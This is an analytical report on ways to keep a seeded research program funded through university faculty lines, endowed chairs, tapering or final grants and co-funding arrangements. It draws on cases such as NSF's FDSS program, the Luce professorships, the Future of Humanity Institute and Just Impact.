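NSF's special conditions for the award cover the hire and the review, but not the eighth step. The university's duty to keep paying comes from its own decision to grant tenure. NSF doesn't ask the university to contribute money during the five years, and forbids applicants to offer any. A university therefore risks little by applying, and could in principle refuse tenure when the subsidy ends.

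NSF was originally meant to pay only part of the salary. NSF's *Faculty Development in the Space Sciences* (2004) let a university request up to $400,000 a year for that part, along with start-up and research money. NSF's *Faculty Development in the Space Sciences (FDSS)* (2014) kept this approach and released no money until NSF had approved the candidate. By NSF's *Faculty Development in the Space Sciences* (2019), the agency was paying the entire academic-year salary. Paying the full salary makes the offer attractive to poorer universities, but it removes an early sign of whether the university really wants the post.

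### What became of the professors

*The Next Decade of Discovery in Solar and Space Physics* (National Academies, 2025) reports that universities hired 17 professors through the program: eight from the 2004 competition, two from 2014 and seven from 2019. Only two have left the university that hired them. Of the ten hired before the 2019 competition, nine received tenure and the tenth became director of a well-known university space physics laboratory.

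At the current maximum of $1.5 million per award, this comes to about $1.7 million for each professor still in place ($1.5 million × 17 ÷ 15). This average is a rough guide because the terms changed and some universities may have received less than the maximum.

A tenure rate of nine in ten is high, but the group is too small to show that the subsidized professors did better than others. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Discuss Tenure Denials* reports that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences denied tenure to 29% of candidates in the most recent two years and 17% in the five years before that. If each of the ten early hires had an 80% chance of getting tenure, at least nine would get it about 38% of the time (10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰).

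It is harder to tell how many of the posts would have existed without the subsidy. George Mason University already planned three new posts in space weather when it asked NSF to support one of them, according to its award summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. It might have made all three hires without help. The money probably mattered more at the University of California, Los Angeles, where state budget problems had prevented the university from replacing its space scientists, according to its summary on Grantome. Comparing the funded universities with those that applied and lost would give a better estimate of the subsidy's effect.

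The program was also small. Employers typically advertised 15 to 25 faculty posts a year in the field between 2001 and 2009, but only seven in 2010. The National Research Council's *Solar and Space Physics* (2013) reports a working group's finding that universities were producing more new doctorates in the field while advertising fewer jobs. Eight subsidized professors could not reverse that trend, even though most already had tenure by then.

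The program could also leave a new professor isolated as the only space scientist on campus, because NSF barred universities that had received one award from applying for another. The National Academies recommended ending this rule and letting universities hire several people at once. Professors with colleagues in the same field can share equipment, recruit students together and fill a specialized course.

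The 2023 call for NSF's *Faculty Development in geoSpace Science (FDSS)* announced competitions every other year from March 2025. Georgia Tech (2024) announced in May that it would hire a professor through the program, but the program's web page is now marked as archived. Professors who have tenure can keep their jobs whether or not NSF holds another competition, which is what a founding funder would want from a handover.

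### The Luce professorships

A private donor can get a university to pay much more of the cost. The Henry Luce Foundation's Clare Boothe Luce Program has offered five-year professorships to women early in their science and engineering careers. Duke University's *Grant to Support Science, Engineering Professorships for Women* (2016) announced $500,000 from the foundation over five years for two new professors in computing and engineering. Duke added $2.5 million, five times the foundation's grant, to fund the posts fully.

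At Duke, a new post cost the donor $250,000, a sixth of NSF's maximum. The foundation paid the same amount per post at the University of Texas at El Paso, according to UTEP's *Clare Booth Luce Professorships in Computer Science and Physics* (2022). A large contribution from the university is good evidence that it intends to keep the post, but also makes it more likely that the university would have created the post without the donor. A founding funder has to decide whether it worries more about the university dropping the post or about paying for one that would have existed anyway.

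There seems to be no count of how many Luce professors received tenure, but Creighton University lists the eight it has had since 1990, each normally supported for five years before tenure. Of the six whose terms have ended, four are listed as associate professors, a rank that usually comes with tenure. The professorship has moved between chemistry, biology, environmental science, mathematics and computer science. This suited the donor's goal of bringing more women into science, but it would not preserve a particular line of research.

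Recent Luce grants have not always created a post. Missouri S&T's *Applications open for Clare Boothe Luce, ADVANCE Professorships* (2025) invited professors the university already employed to apply for the title, which came with an extra $7,000 a year. Penn State's *Henry Luce Foundation to fund program focused on supporting women STEM faculty* (2026) describes a $700,000 grant for a five-year, university-wide program. Its Luce professorships are also open to existing faculty. These grants may help the people who receive them, but a founding funder that wants an additional researcher has to specify that the position must be new.

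### What an endowed chair costs

A university spends a fixed share of an endowment each year, often between 4% and 5%, and reinvests the rest of the return. The gift a chair requires is therefore:

endowment = yearly cost of the post ÷ yearly payout rate

At a payout of 4.5%, a post that costs $250,000 a year needs an endowment of about $5.6 million. The real cost may be higher. NSF's limit is $300,000 a year, and Duke's two posts also cost $300,000 a year each if the combined $3 million covers their first five years. A post at that cost needs an endowment of about $6.7 million.

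The imaginary program's entire $6 million seed grant would not quite pay for such a chair. The same money could instead support ten people for three years or subsidize four faculty lines at NSF's maximum. A subsidized line costs the program less than a chair because the university takes on most of the lifetime cost, which it will do only if it wants professors in the subject.

Inflation can also erode an endowment. Suppose the investments return 6% a year, the university spends 4.5%, and the cost of the post rises by 3%. The endowment then grows by roughly 1.5% a year, so after 20 years its income covers about 75% of the cost (1.015²⁰ ÷ 1.03²⁰). To keep up, the investments would have to return about 7.5%. A donor should ask who pays if returns fall short, because a university that has to make up the difference may prefer to leave the post empty for a while.

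### AI safety at Carnegie Mellon

In AI safety, a few million dollars was enough to open the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University without an endowment. The lab tries to adapt game theory (the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do) to advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on getting them to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000, its first major grant, and its own donor, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, gave another $3 million. The lab opened under Vincent Conitzer, previously a professor at Duke, and began recruiting a postdoc and doctoral students.

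At the imaginary program's rate of $200,000 a person per year, $3.5 million pays for 17.5 years of one person's work, or five people for three and a half years. As an endowment, it would produce only $157,500 a year, well short of the cost of a professor. The funders therefore got far more research in the short term than they would have from a chair, but the jobs they paid for need new grants to continue.

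The lab does have one important advantage over a center with only temporary staff. Conitzer is a professor in the university's computer science department. If the grants stopped, the postdocs would have to leave, but Conitzer could keep supervising students and working on the same questions. A founding funder can get some of the durability of a faculty line at no extra cost by building a center around someone who already has tenure and is likely to stay interested.

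New public money has mostly the same limits. A $1.5 million AI Forge award lasts only one year, although the same amount would pay for a new professor for five years under NSF's terms.

### Why Oxford didn't protect the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute lasted 19 years at Oxford, a university that has been teaching for more than 900. It was a center within the Faculty of Philosophy, and grants and donations paid for much of its work. In 2020, the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money, and it closed four years later.

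The closure is mainly evidence about grant-funded centers, though funders often take it as a reason to avoid universities altogether. The faculty declined to renew the contracts of the institute's researchers, which it could not have done to professors with permanent posts. The case also shows that funding doesn't make a center safe, since the institute still had donors and much of its largest grant was unspent. A center needs its host's permission to hire, and a philosophy department has less reason to give that permission than a fiscal sponsor, which earns a fee on every grant.

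Open Philanthropy, which gave that grant, could have tried to protect the work by endowing chairs instead. At a 4.5% payout, the £13.3 million would have produced about £600,000 a year, enough for two professors at £250,000 each. They could have stayed after 2024 and continued to supervise doctoral students. But the university would have chosen the professors, and a committee of philosophers might well have preferred someone more conventional to someone working on the long-term future of humanity. The other researchers would still have needed contracts from the faculty.

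Nineteen years is also a long life for an organization in this field. The institute's place at Oxford helped it recruit students and made an unfamiliar subject more respectable, and its AI governance team grew strong enough to leave and operate independently. A university center won't last forever, but it is a reasonable choice for a founding funder that wants a place to develop people and ideas for 10 or 15 years.

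### Does tenure protect a topic or a person?

Tenure protects a researcher's job and lets them change topics. Daniel Murfet's career shows how this can both help and endanger a seeded program. Murfet had a tenured post in pure mathematics at the University of Melbourne and could take up singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's research, without a funder's approval. He then gave up the post to become head of research at Timaeus. When Resolution's founders announced the organization under its first name, Sequent, they presented his move as a sign that it could attract strong theorists.

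AI safety gained from Murfet's freedom to change subjects, but the same freedom is a risk for a founding funder that pays for a faculty line. An AI safety professor can get tenure and then switch to a subject they find more interesting. The professor can also leave for a company or nonprofit, and the department can then fill the line with someone who has never worked on AI safety.

NSF guards against the second risk while its funding lasts. If the professor leaves during the five years, NSF can end the award, let the university support another tenure-track professor in a closely related field, or allow a new search. After the five years, the university decides how to fill the position. By then, the professor may have established courses and attracted students, which would give the department a practical reason to choose a similar replacement. This may be why NSF puts so much weight on teaching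 plans, although it also aims to train more space scientists.

An endowed chair can protect a topic for longer because the gift agreement can name the subject. Princeton accepted a professorship with a narrow subject in 2000, according to the university's *Princeton awarded Henry R. Luce Professorship in Information Technology, Consciousness and Culture* (2000). The Luce Foundation committed to six years of support, with a possible three-year extension, and the university promised to continue the professorship afterward. The foundation's support was temporary rather than an endowment, but a donor could attach a similarly specific title to a permanent gift.

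If a chair's title is specific, its subject may become outdated. A chair for research on the safety of one type of neural network could be obsolete before its first holder retires. "The safety of advanced AI systems" is a better description, though it is broad enough to cover research that the donor considers unimportant, and no wording can force a professor to work hard on a problem they no longer care about.

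Tenure protects the researcher rather than a particular topic, and for AI safety this may be better on balance. The field's problems change quickly, and a tenured researcher can follow them without waiting for a new grant. The funder should choose a university post when it trusts the researcher's judgment about what to study next. If it cares mainly about one question, a restricted grant to a nonprofit gives it more control, as long as it is willing to keep paying.

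### Slow hiring, low pay and limited computing

Universities hire slowly. In December 2019, The College of New Jersey announced a Luce grant for a new physics professor. The college planned to search during the 2020–2021 academic year and have the professor start in August 2021, 20 months after the announcement (TCNJ, 2019).

On the same schedule, the imaginary program would need an agreement with a university by its 16th month for a professor to arrive when the seed grant ends. If the university's application also took six months to review, the university would have to submit it by the tenth month, when the program might not have published anything yet. The tenure decision would come about five years after the professor arrived, near the end of the program's eighth year.

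AI could change a great deal in that time. If events have a 5% chance each year of making the research pointless, the research has a 66% chance of still mattering after eight years (0.95⁸). If the yearly chance is 30%, that falls to about 6% (0.7⁸). Someone who expects superintelligent AI within a few years has little reason to wait for a university, except in case that forecast is wrong.

Pay is another obstacle. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the pay of tenured and tenure-track faculty has stayed flat and fallen behind inflation. Resolution pays well above nonprofit salaries, and the large AI companies compete for the same people. NSF's subsidy normally covers only nine months of salary a year, so professors who want summer pay have to find it elsewhere. Tenure appeals to people who value security, but it appeals less to a researcher who could save several years' salary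 during a short spell in industry.

Computing needs may determine whether a university position suits experimental work. The imaginary program's computing costs $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, which is as much as NSF's yearly award for one professor. A professor could win other grants or use the university's own machines, but a mathematics department is unlikely to have the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their most capable models.

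The balance is better for research that mostly needs people and time, such as Conitzer's game theory and the work of the former MIRI researchers, although even the agent foundations team now hopes to benefit from AI tools. Universities can also train people who need years of guidance, which Resolution initially chose not to do. Sequent's founders asked in their announcement for ideas on how the field could create "postdoc-like positions" for younger researchers.

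Suppose that two members of the imaginary program become professors and each has four doctoral students, who take four years to finish. They would train two new researchers a year, twice as many as a ten-person program needs if it loses one person annually. Only 10% to 20% of people with doctorates find permanent academic posts, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education. At that rate, the two professors would train one future professor every two and a half to five years. Most of their students would work outside academia, but they would still contribute to the field if nonprofits, companies and governments hired them for AI safety research.

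### What to agree with a university

The imaginary program could try to create two new faculty positions at one university, so that neither professor is isolated. At $300,000 a year each, the positions would cost $3 million over five years. If the university paid half, the founding funder would pay $1.5 million, a quarter of the seed grant. The remaining $4.5 million would support the other eight people for about two years and ten months.

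Because the subsidy runs beyond the seed grant, the funder must commit that money separately. It can copy NSF's 2014 rule and pay nothing until the new professor has accepted the job. It should also ask for things NSF doesn't require, most importantly a written promise that the university will pay the full salary from the sixth year, with the salary line in the department's own budget. If either professor leaves within ten years, the agreement can also require the university to advertise a position in the same broad field or return part of the subsidy.

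The funder can describe the field of a professorship but shouldn't expect to choose who is hired. If the university runs an open search, as NSF requires, the program's researchers will have to compete with other applicants and may lose to someone who has published more in established journals. They will need a salary from another source until the search ends, and another place to work if they aren't hired.

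## Multi-year, tapering and final grants

A university can take 20 months to fill a post, and a new charity may need longer to find its second large donor. The founding funder's payment schedule partly determines whether a program survives the wait.

### What each schedule commits the funder to

Under annual renewal, the funder pays for one year and decides toward the end of it whether to pay for another. The funder risks little because it can stop paying once the research is no longer worth doing. The program never has more than 12 months of guaranteed money, and has far less while it waits for each decision.

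A fixed multi-year grant, such as the imaginary program's seed grant, sets the total and the end date at the start. The agreement determines how firm the promise is. If the funder may cancel later payments after a disappointing report, the staff are hardly more secure than under annual renewal.

A rolling grant is a multi-year grant that the funder extends before it runs out. Suppose the funder promises three years and then adds a year at the end of each one. The program always has at least two years of guaranteed money, so the funder owes it at least $4 million at any time. If the funder decides not to extend, the staff have two years to find something else. But until then, they have no end date to plan for and little reason to look for other donors.

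The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, has offered biologists something similar. It typically appointed them for five years and gave those it didn't reappoint two more years of funding, so they could look for other money without closing their labs (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, *Incentives and Creativity*, 2009).

A tapering grant shrinks each year on a schedule the funder announces in advance. The funder commits to spreading the money over more years than it would last at the full rate, and to ending the payments when the schedule ends.

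A final grant is a payment that the funder announces will be its last. Open Philanthropy made one to Common Justice, a criminal justice nonprofit, because earlier support had achieved its aims and the nonprofit had gained several other major donors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Common Justice — General Support*. A final grant can also pay for an orderly closure. For the imaginary program, $1 million would cover three months' notice for all ten people and leave $500,000 to support students and document the code.

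With milestone payments, the funder releases money when the program reaches a stated target. For example, $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Milestones work best for things the staff control, such as recruiting a team or publishing a dataset. If a payment depends on a research result, the staff have a reason to pick a question whose answer they can already guess.

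### A taper for the imaginary program

Suppose the founding funder has $5 million for the program, which costs $2 million a year. The funder could taper its support, paying 100% of the budget in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% in the next three. Or it could pay the full cost until the money runs out halfway through the third year.

| Year | Taper: funder pays | Taper: outside money needed | Full funding: funder pays | Full funding: outside money needed |
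|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | None | $2 million | None |
| 2 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | None |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | None | $2 million |
| 5 | None | $2 million | None | $2 million |

Either way, the program has to find $3 million elsewhere by the end of the fourth year, and $2 million a year after that. With the taper, it needs the first $500,000 in its second year, and the amount then rises in steps. With full funding, it needs no other money for 30 months and then has to replace its entire income at once.

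#### When fundraising has to succeed

Fundraising has to start well before the money is needed. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, take 8 to 20 months from application to payment (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*). Some private donors are much faster. But if a donor takes eight months, the program on a taper has to apply by the end of its fourth month, when it has almost no results to show. With full funding, it can wait until the end of its 22nd month.

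Staff also need warning. One scientist told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required giving six months' notice to employees whose funding was not yet secure. Under that rule, the program on a taper would have to warn two or three people after only six months if it had found no other donor, while the fully funded program would have to warn all ten after two years.

#### Contracts and doctoral students

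A program can safely offer only the contracts that its guaranteed money covers. With full funding, all ten people can have 30-month contracts. With the taper, two or three people can have guaranteed four-year contracts, and similar numbers can have guaranteed contracts of three years, two years and one year. The shorter contracts could go to postdocs and visitors who expect to move on anyway. Some of the scientists Tham and colleagues interviewed already try to time their hiring so that postdocs and students leave around the date a grant might lapse.

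A doctoral student who starts on the first day and takes four years can finish under the taper, provided the program reserves part of each payment. Under full funding, the money runs out a year and a half before that student finishes. If the doctorate takes five years, the money runs out one year early under the taper and two and a half years early under full funding.

The program can avoid the problem by setting the student's money aside at the start. If a student costs $80,000 a year, a four-year doctorate costs $320,000, which is just under two months of the program's budget. The university or another charity could hold the money, so that the student would still be paid if the program closed.

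#### If other donors come late, or never

If no other donor appears, each schedule pays for 25 person-years of work. Under the taper, the program shrinks to seven or eight people in the second year, five in the third and two or three in the fourth. With full funding, it keeps all ten people for 30 months and then has no staff.

Suppose a new donor offers to cover the whole shortfall from some later date. If the money starts after two years, full funding is clearly better, because the fully funded program will have lost nobody, while the other will have spent a year short of two or three people.

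If the offer starts after three years, the comparison is harder. The tapered program has lost 7.5 person-years of work but still has about five people who know the subject and can train new colleagues. The fully funded program has lost only five person-years but has had no money for six months and may have no staff left.

Full funding is also more flexible. At every point in the four years, the funder has paid out at least as much as under the taper. If the program is allowed to save, it can create its own taper by spending less than it receives. A program on a taper would have to borrow to spend as if it were fully funded. A taper is therefore worth imposing only if it changes people's behavior, for example by making the staff look for donors sooner or by convincing other donors that their money is needed.

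### What a funding gap does to staff

Even a short gap between grants can drive people out of research. Tham and colleagues studied R01s, the NIH's standard research grants, which usually run for four or five years. They compared labs whose grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal with labs whose funding was continuous. All of the grants were eventually renewed, so the affected labs faced only a delay. About one in five grants lapsed, and the median gap was 88 days.

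The researchers linked payroll records from 33 universities to confidential US tax records. This let them follow about 4,200 people in 600 labs that depended on a single R01 grant, and about 13,500 people in 1,200 labs that had more than one.

In the single-grant labs, a funding lapse raised the share of people without a US job by 3 percentage points, or almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. Among graduate students and postdocs, the share rose by 6.1 points. About half of the additional people without a US job had left the country, and most of them published less than before. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

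A lapse in funding had no detectable effect on whether professors kept their jobs, or on anyone in labs with several grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Much of the damage probably happens early, while nobody in the lab knows whether the money will come. One scientist recalled a technician who had started another job by the time the grant was renewed.

A seeded program with one funder resembles a single-grant lab, but it is worse off when its founding funder leaves, because its grant will never be renewed. Tham and colleagues excluded such grants. Their main measure also counts only people who disappeared from American employment, so it would leave out an AI safety researcher who took a well-paid job on something unrelated. That is probably the more common loss in a field where large companies are hiring.

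The result for labs with several grants is the best evidence for a taper, but it directly supports only having several funders. If the taper works, the program has two or three donors by its third year, so it loses only one of several grants when the founding funder leaves. A program that found a second donor while still fully funded would have the same protection.

A founding funder that intends to renew can prevent most of this harm by deciding six months before the grant ends. It can also promise to cover the first three months of any delay, which would cost $500,000 for the imaginary program. Universities seldom cover these delays themselves. The scientists in the study expected any bridge funding from their university to be small, and a grants administrator said such funding was more likely to pay for equipment than for salaries.

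### Do longer grants lead to better research?

Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists on long-term and short-term funding. They followed 73 researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH grants. The economists weighted this group to resemble the Hughes researchers in age, field, past funding and earlier successes.

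The Hughes researchers published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more failures, meaning papers that drew fewer citations, relative to other work of the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment. They had apparently taken bigger risks, since a group that was simply better would probably not fail more often.

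This is hard to attribute to the length of the grants, because the institute also gave its researchers generous budgets, detailed feedback and permission to change projects. Its first review was lenient, so a researcher could spend several years on an idea that failed and still be reappointed. The two groups may also have differed in ways that the weighting could not correct.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking US professors about imaginary grants. Each professor received a random offer of $100,000 to $2 million over 2 to 10 years, and chose the two most important changes it would allow in their research. They analyzed answers from 4,175 professors. Only 3.3% of the professors they emailed completed the survey, though the respondents were similar to the others in grants and publications.

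Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. Even among tenured professors, a realistic increase in grant length of 15% to 30% changed the share who chose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

The professors also cared much more about the size of a grant than its length. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 for one more year to spend the rest.

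Few people in a seeded program have tenure, so the founding funder should not expect a longer grant alone to make their research bolder. The professors' preference for money over time is less relevant to them, because most of the professors had a salary that did not depend on the grant, while a program's staff lose their income when it ends. Myers and Tham also found that researchers who could easily get money elsewhere cared least about grant length, and a new program can seldom get money easily. The funder can at least let the program spend leftover money after the official end date, which costs the funder almost nothing.

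Nonprofit leaders in general say longer grants help them plan and hire. In *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) surveyed 212 nonprofit leaders for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations, and asked about general support lasting at least two years. Of the leaders who described its benefits, 66% mentioned planning for the future, 30% more time for their work, and 26% hiring and keeping staff. One explained that with only a year of guaranteed money, the organization sometimes offered only temporary jobs.

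These answers are unsurprising from grant recipients, and they don't measure whether the organizations achieved more. They do fit the finding that researchers leave when funding becomes uncertain. For a seeded program, keeping staff is a better-supported reason to want a long grant than encouraging more adventurous science.

Foundations rarely give multi-year, unrestricted grants. In the decade before the COVID-19 pandemic, 57% of the grants in the center's data lasted at least two years and 21% were unrestricted, but only 12.4% were both. Buteau and colleagues also surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, most of whom wanted to give more multi-year general support. The researchers found no major obstacle and concluded that foundations hadn't made it a priority.

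The executives did see one advantage in single-year grants, which is that they leave a foundation free to respond to new opportunities. That flexibility matters more than usual in AI safety, as ARIA's change of plan showed. A three-year grant with a rolling extension is a reasonable compromise, because it lets staff plan two years ahead and lets the funder leave without breaking a promise.

### How funders and grantees remember an exit

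Much less is known about what happens when a funder leaves. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) surveyed members of Independent Sector, an American association of foundations and nonprofits, in 2018. Of the 407 organizations invited, 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the survey, a response rate of 10.6%. Only about 15 of the foundations and 18 of the nonprofits answered the questions about an exit.

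The two groups gave very different accounts:

| | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
| The foundation helped grantees build their capacity | 64% | 6% |
| The foundation had a well-developed exit plan | 100% | 39% |
| Most common length of notice | Two to three years | One year or less |

So few nonprofits answered that 6% represents just one of them. Behrens and Gordillo could not match the nonprofits with the foundations that had stopped funding them, so the two columns may describe different exits. Foundations proud of their planning and nonprofits with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. Still, the gap is wide enough that a funder should not assume its grantees have understood its plans.

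Foundations made their last grant in a field an average of four years after deciding to leave it. Yet one of the two nonprofits that gave interviews had less than three months' notice, after eight or nine years of steady support. It had expected several more years of funding, and had to change its staffing and start emergency fundraising.

Nearly 80% of the nonprofits reported that the exit had harmed their work, and more than 60% cut or ended programs. Half of the foundations that gave multi-year exit grants reduced the payments each year. Behrens and Gordillo did not compare the results of tapered and level payments, so the survey can't show which works better.

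Some foundations in the survey switched to unrestricted money for the last payment so that the grantee could use it flexibly. Nonprofits valued this, but found unrestricted money the hardest kind to replace. The imaginary program should therefore spend an unrestricted final grant on costs that will end, such as the move to a new host, rather than on hiring permanent staff.

Five of the foundations had tried to find new donors for their grantees, four of them through personal introductions. Two of the four foundations interviewed had also done this, and both found it difficult and not always successful. A founding funder can make introductions with very little effort, but it should not count on them when planning its departure.

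### Just Impact

Open Philanthropy set a public deadline when it left criminal justice reform. In November 2021, the program became Just Impact, an independent fund and advisory group that aims to reduce the number of people in American prisons. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, announced about $50 million in seed funding over three and a half years.

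Open Philanthropy had been impressed with the team but concluded the money would do more good in global health. Its leaders hoped other donors would take over much of the cost, and thought independence would help because donors might prefer to support a separate organization.

The seed grant worked like the first step of a taper. Open Philanthropy had given more than $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year. The seed grant averaged about $14 million a year, roughly a third less. To match the earlier rate, Just Impact needed about $26 million from other donors over the grant's term.

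It seems to have found that money early. By April 2023 it had raised more than $90 million, according to a biography of its founder, Chloe Cockburn, in Stamerjohn, Tremillo and colleagues (2023), *2023 Family Philanthropy Leadership Retreat*. It's unclear from the biography whether this total includes the seed grant. If so, other donors had given or promised about $40 million in 17 months, and Open Philanthropy's share was about 56%. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy's share was about 36%.

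There seems to be no public total for mid-2025, when the three and a half years ended. Donors to Just Impact's fund can remain anonymous, according to InfluenceWatch's hostile profile *Just Impact Fund*, so an outside count is difficult. InfluenceWatch also credits the fund with advising on more than $250 million in grants, but Cockburn probably handled that sum before Just Impact existed. The 2023 figure is a good sign, but it can't show whether the organization could manage without Open Philanthropy two years later.

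The deadline was also less firm than it looked. Robinson and Berger wrote in the announcement that Open Philanthropy would keep reviewing the right level of support and might continue it beyond the seed grant. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in May 2024 and now lists $52 million over the same three and a half years, which is a small increase at most.

Just Impact had advantages that few research programs could match. Its staff were professional grantmakers, and Cockburn had already advised other donors on more than $100 million while working at Open Philanthropy. Raising money was still hard. In the Aspen Institute's *An Interview with Chloe Cockburn of Just Impact Advisors*, Cockburn compared it to auditioning for films, because most prospective donors don't end up giving. A researcher who has never asked anyone for money would probably need either more than three and a half years or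 a colleague with Cockburn's contacts to do as well.

### Will the funder keep to its deadline?

The argument for a taper is that it reveals a fundraising problem early enough to solve it. If the imaginary program can't find $500,000 for its second year, it finds out while $3 million of the grant is still to come. With full funding, it might not seriously try to raise money until the end of its second year, when only $1 million is left. The early reductions are also small enough for a modest donor to cover, while few donors could replace $2 million a year at once.

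This fails if no other donor wants the work. The $837,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AFFINE and Sam Eisenstat in 2025 would have covered the second year of the taper, but not the $1 million needed in the third. After that, the program would shrink as fast as the grant did. The leaders would spend much of their time on hopeless applications, and the researchers with the best offers elsewhere would probably leave first.

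Before choosing a schedule, a founding funder can check for this by asking two or three other donors whether they would consider paying $500,000 a year for such work. If they all refuse, the funder should either accept being the main funder for as long as the work matters, or plan a final grant and an orderly end.

A taper also fails if people expect the founding funder to relent. They have reason to, because a funder that started a program out of concern for the problem will find it painful to let ten good researchers go. Staff may then put less effort into fundraising, and other donors may hold back.

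Suppose another donor thinks that $500,000 would buy work worth $800,000 to it if the founding funder really leaves, and nothing extra if the founding funder stays. If p is the chance that the founding funder relents, the donor should give only when:

(1 − p) × $800,000 > $500,000

The donor therefore gives only if it estimates that chance at below 37.5%. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's renewals for Epoch AI and others make an estimate that low harder to justify, even though the renewals may have been wise.

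Azoulay and colleagues discuss a similar problem in the theory behind their study. A funder that wants bold research does best if it can promise not to drop people after poor early results. With a taper, the funder has to promise to stop funding. Either promise affects behavior only if people believe it, and the funder will be tempted to break it because doing so may later seem sensible.

A deadline is most believable when the funder can't easily move it. A foundation that will spend all its money and close by a fixed date can't extend its funding past that date. Grantees may also accept this kind of ending better. In the 2018 survey, nonprofits whose funder was closing rated it an average of 6.7 out of 7 for fair treatment, against 4.4 where the funder had changed its strategy. But only three nonprofits were in the first group, so the difference may be chance.

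A funder that will continue to exist can publish the schedule, write it into the grant agreement, and state in advance the largest final grant it would make. If the maximum is $500,000, other donors know that the founding funder will not cover a shortfall of $1.5 million. The funder should also repeat the end date every year, because few of the nonprofits in the survey remembered any mention of an exit in their agreements.

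Sometimes a funder will realize that it doesn't want to leave. It can then promise to pay a fixed minority of the budget for as long as the work is good. At 40%, this would be $800,000 a year for the imaginary program. Other donors have more reason to believe such a promise, because the funder would not regret keeping it. The program would have to raise the remaining $1.2 million, and if it succeeded, it would pass the organization test with its founding funder still contributing.

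If the funder does mean to leave, it can delay the first cut until the program has some results. The original $6 million seed grant would cover the whole budget for two years, then two-thirds in the third year and one-third in the fourth. The program would need about $670,000 from others in the third year, $1.33 million in the fourth and $2 million in the fifth. If an application takes eight months, the program would have until the 16th month to apply for the first of this money, a year longer than under the $5 million taper.

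## Sharing the cost among several funders from the start

Co-funding, in which two or more funders pay for the same program, can begin with the first payment, whereas a taper brings in other funders only when the founding funder starts to leave. If one funder leaves a co-funded program, the program still has some income, and the remaining funders already know the researchers. But the founding funder gives up some control, and the program has to satisfy several donors.

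### Five forms of co-funding

With parallel grants, each funder signs its own agreement with the host and chooses what to pay for. One funder might give the imaginary program $1 million a year for experiments, while a second gives $1 million a year for theory. The funders don't have to coordinate, but they may leave shared costs such as accounting unfunded.

In a pooled fund, several donors put money into one account, and a single selection process determines which projects receive it. Donors can influence the rules and the choice of reviewers, but they normally can't pick individual projects.

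Under a matching condition, a funder pays only if others commit a stated amount. A conditional pledge is a donor's promise, made before any grant is signed, to pay only if others also pay. ARIA's abandoned competition used both. Applicants needed outside commitments equal to 20% of ARIA's grant, and donors could make those commitments conditional on ARIA's award.

Finally, a funder can cap its own share of the budget, for example at 40%.

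| Form | Who chooses the research | If one funder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel grants | Each funder, for the part it pays for | The program loses that part and keeps the rest |
| Pooled fund | One panel or administrator | The pool has less money for its next round |
| Matching condition | The funder that sets the condition, though others can block the grant by not joining | The program can lose the match as well |
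| Conditional pledge | Each donor, when it decides whether to join | Before the program starts, the other pledges lapse. Afterward, the agreements decide |
| Cap on one funder's share | The program and several funders, since nobody can pay for everything | The capped funder may have to pay less too |

A cap can make a loss worse. If a funder will pay no more than a fixed share of the program's actual budget, the other funders' money limits the total:

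largest budget = other funders' money ÷ (1 − cap)

If one funder caps its share at 40% of the budget and others give $1.2 million, the budget can reach $2 million. If a donor who gives $600,000 then leaves, the maximum budget falls to $1 million, and the capped funder has to cut its payment from $800,000 to $400,000. A one-to-one match that applies every year creates a similar problem, because when a donor withdraws $500,000, the program also loses $500,000 in matching money. The funders can avoid both problems by agreeing to fix the capped or matching funder's payment in dollars once the other donors have signed.

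### Why each funder waits for another

Suppose two donors each think that a year of the imaginary program's work is worth $3 million to them. Either would gain by paying the full $2 million, but each would gain more if the other paid:

| | First donor's gain | Second donor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| First donor pays everything | $1 million | $3 million |
| They split the cost | $2 million | $2 million |
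| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 |

Economists call this the free-rider problem. Once the first donor has committed the full cost, the second has no reason to contribute. The first donor could instead offer $1 million on condition that the second gives the same. Like the deadline of a taper, this condition works only if the second donor believes it is final. If p is the chance that the first donor would pay for everything after a refusal, refusing is worth p × $3 million to the second donor and accepting is worth $2 million. The second donor should therefore accept only if p is below two-thirds.

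If each donor instead values the work at only $1.5 million, neither would pay the full $2 million alone, and a donor who gave $1 million first might get half a program. A conditional pledge removes that risk. It is also believable, because the donor would lose by covering the whole cost. Such pledges should therefore work better between two moderately interested donors than when they come from a funder that would obviously pay for everything if it had to.

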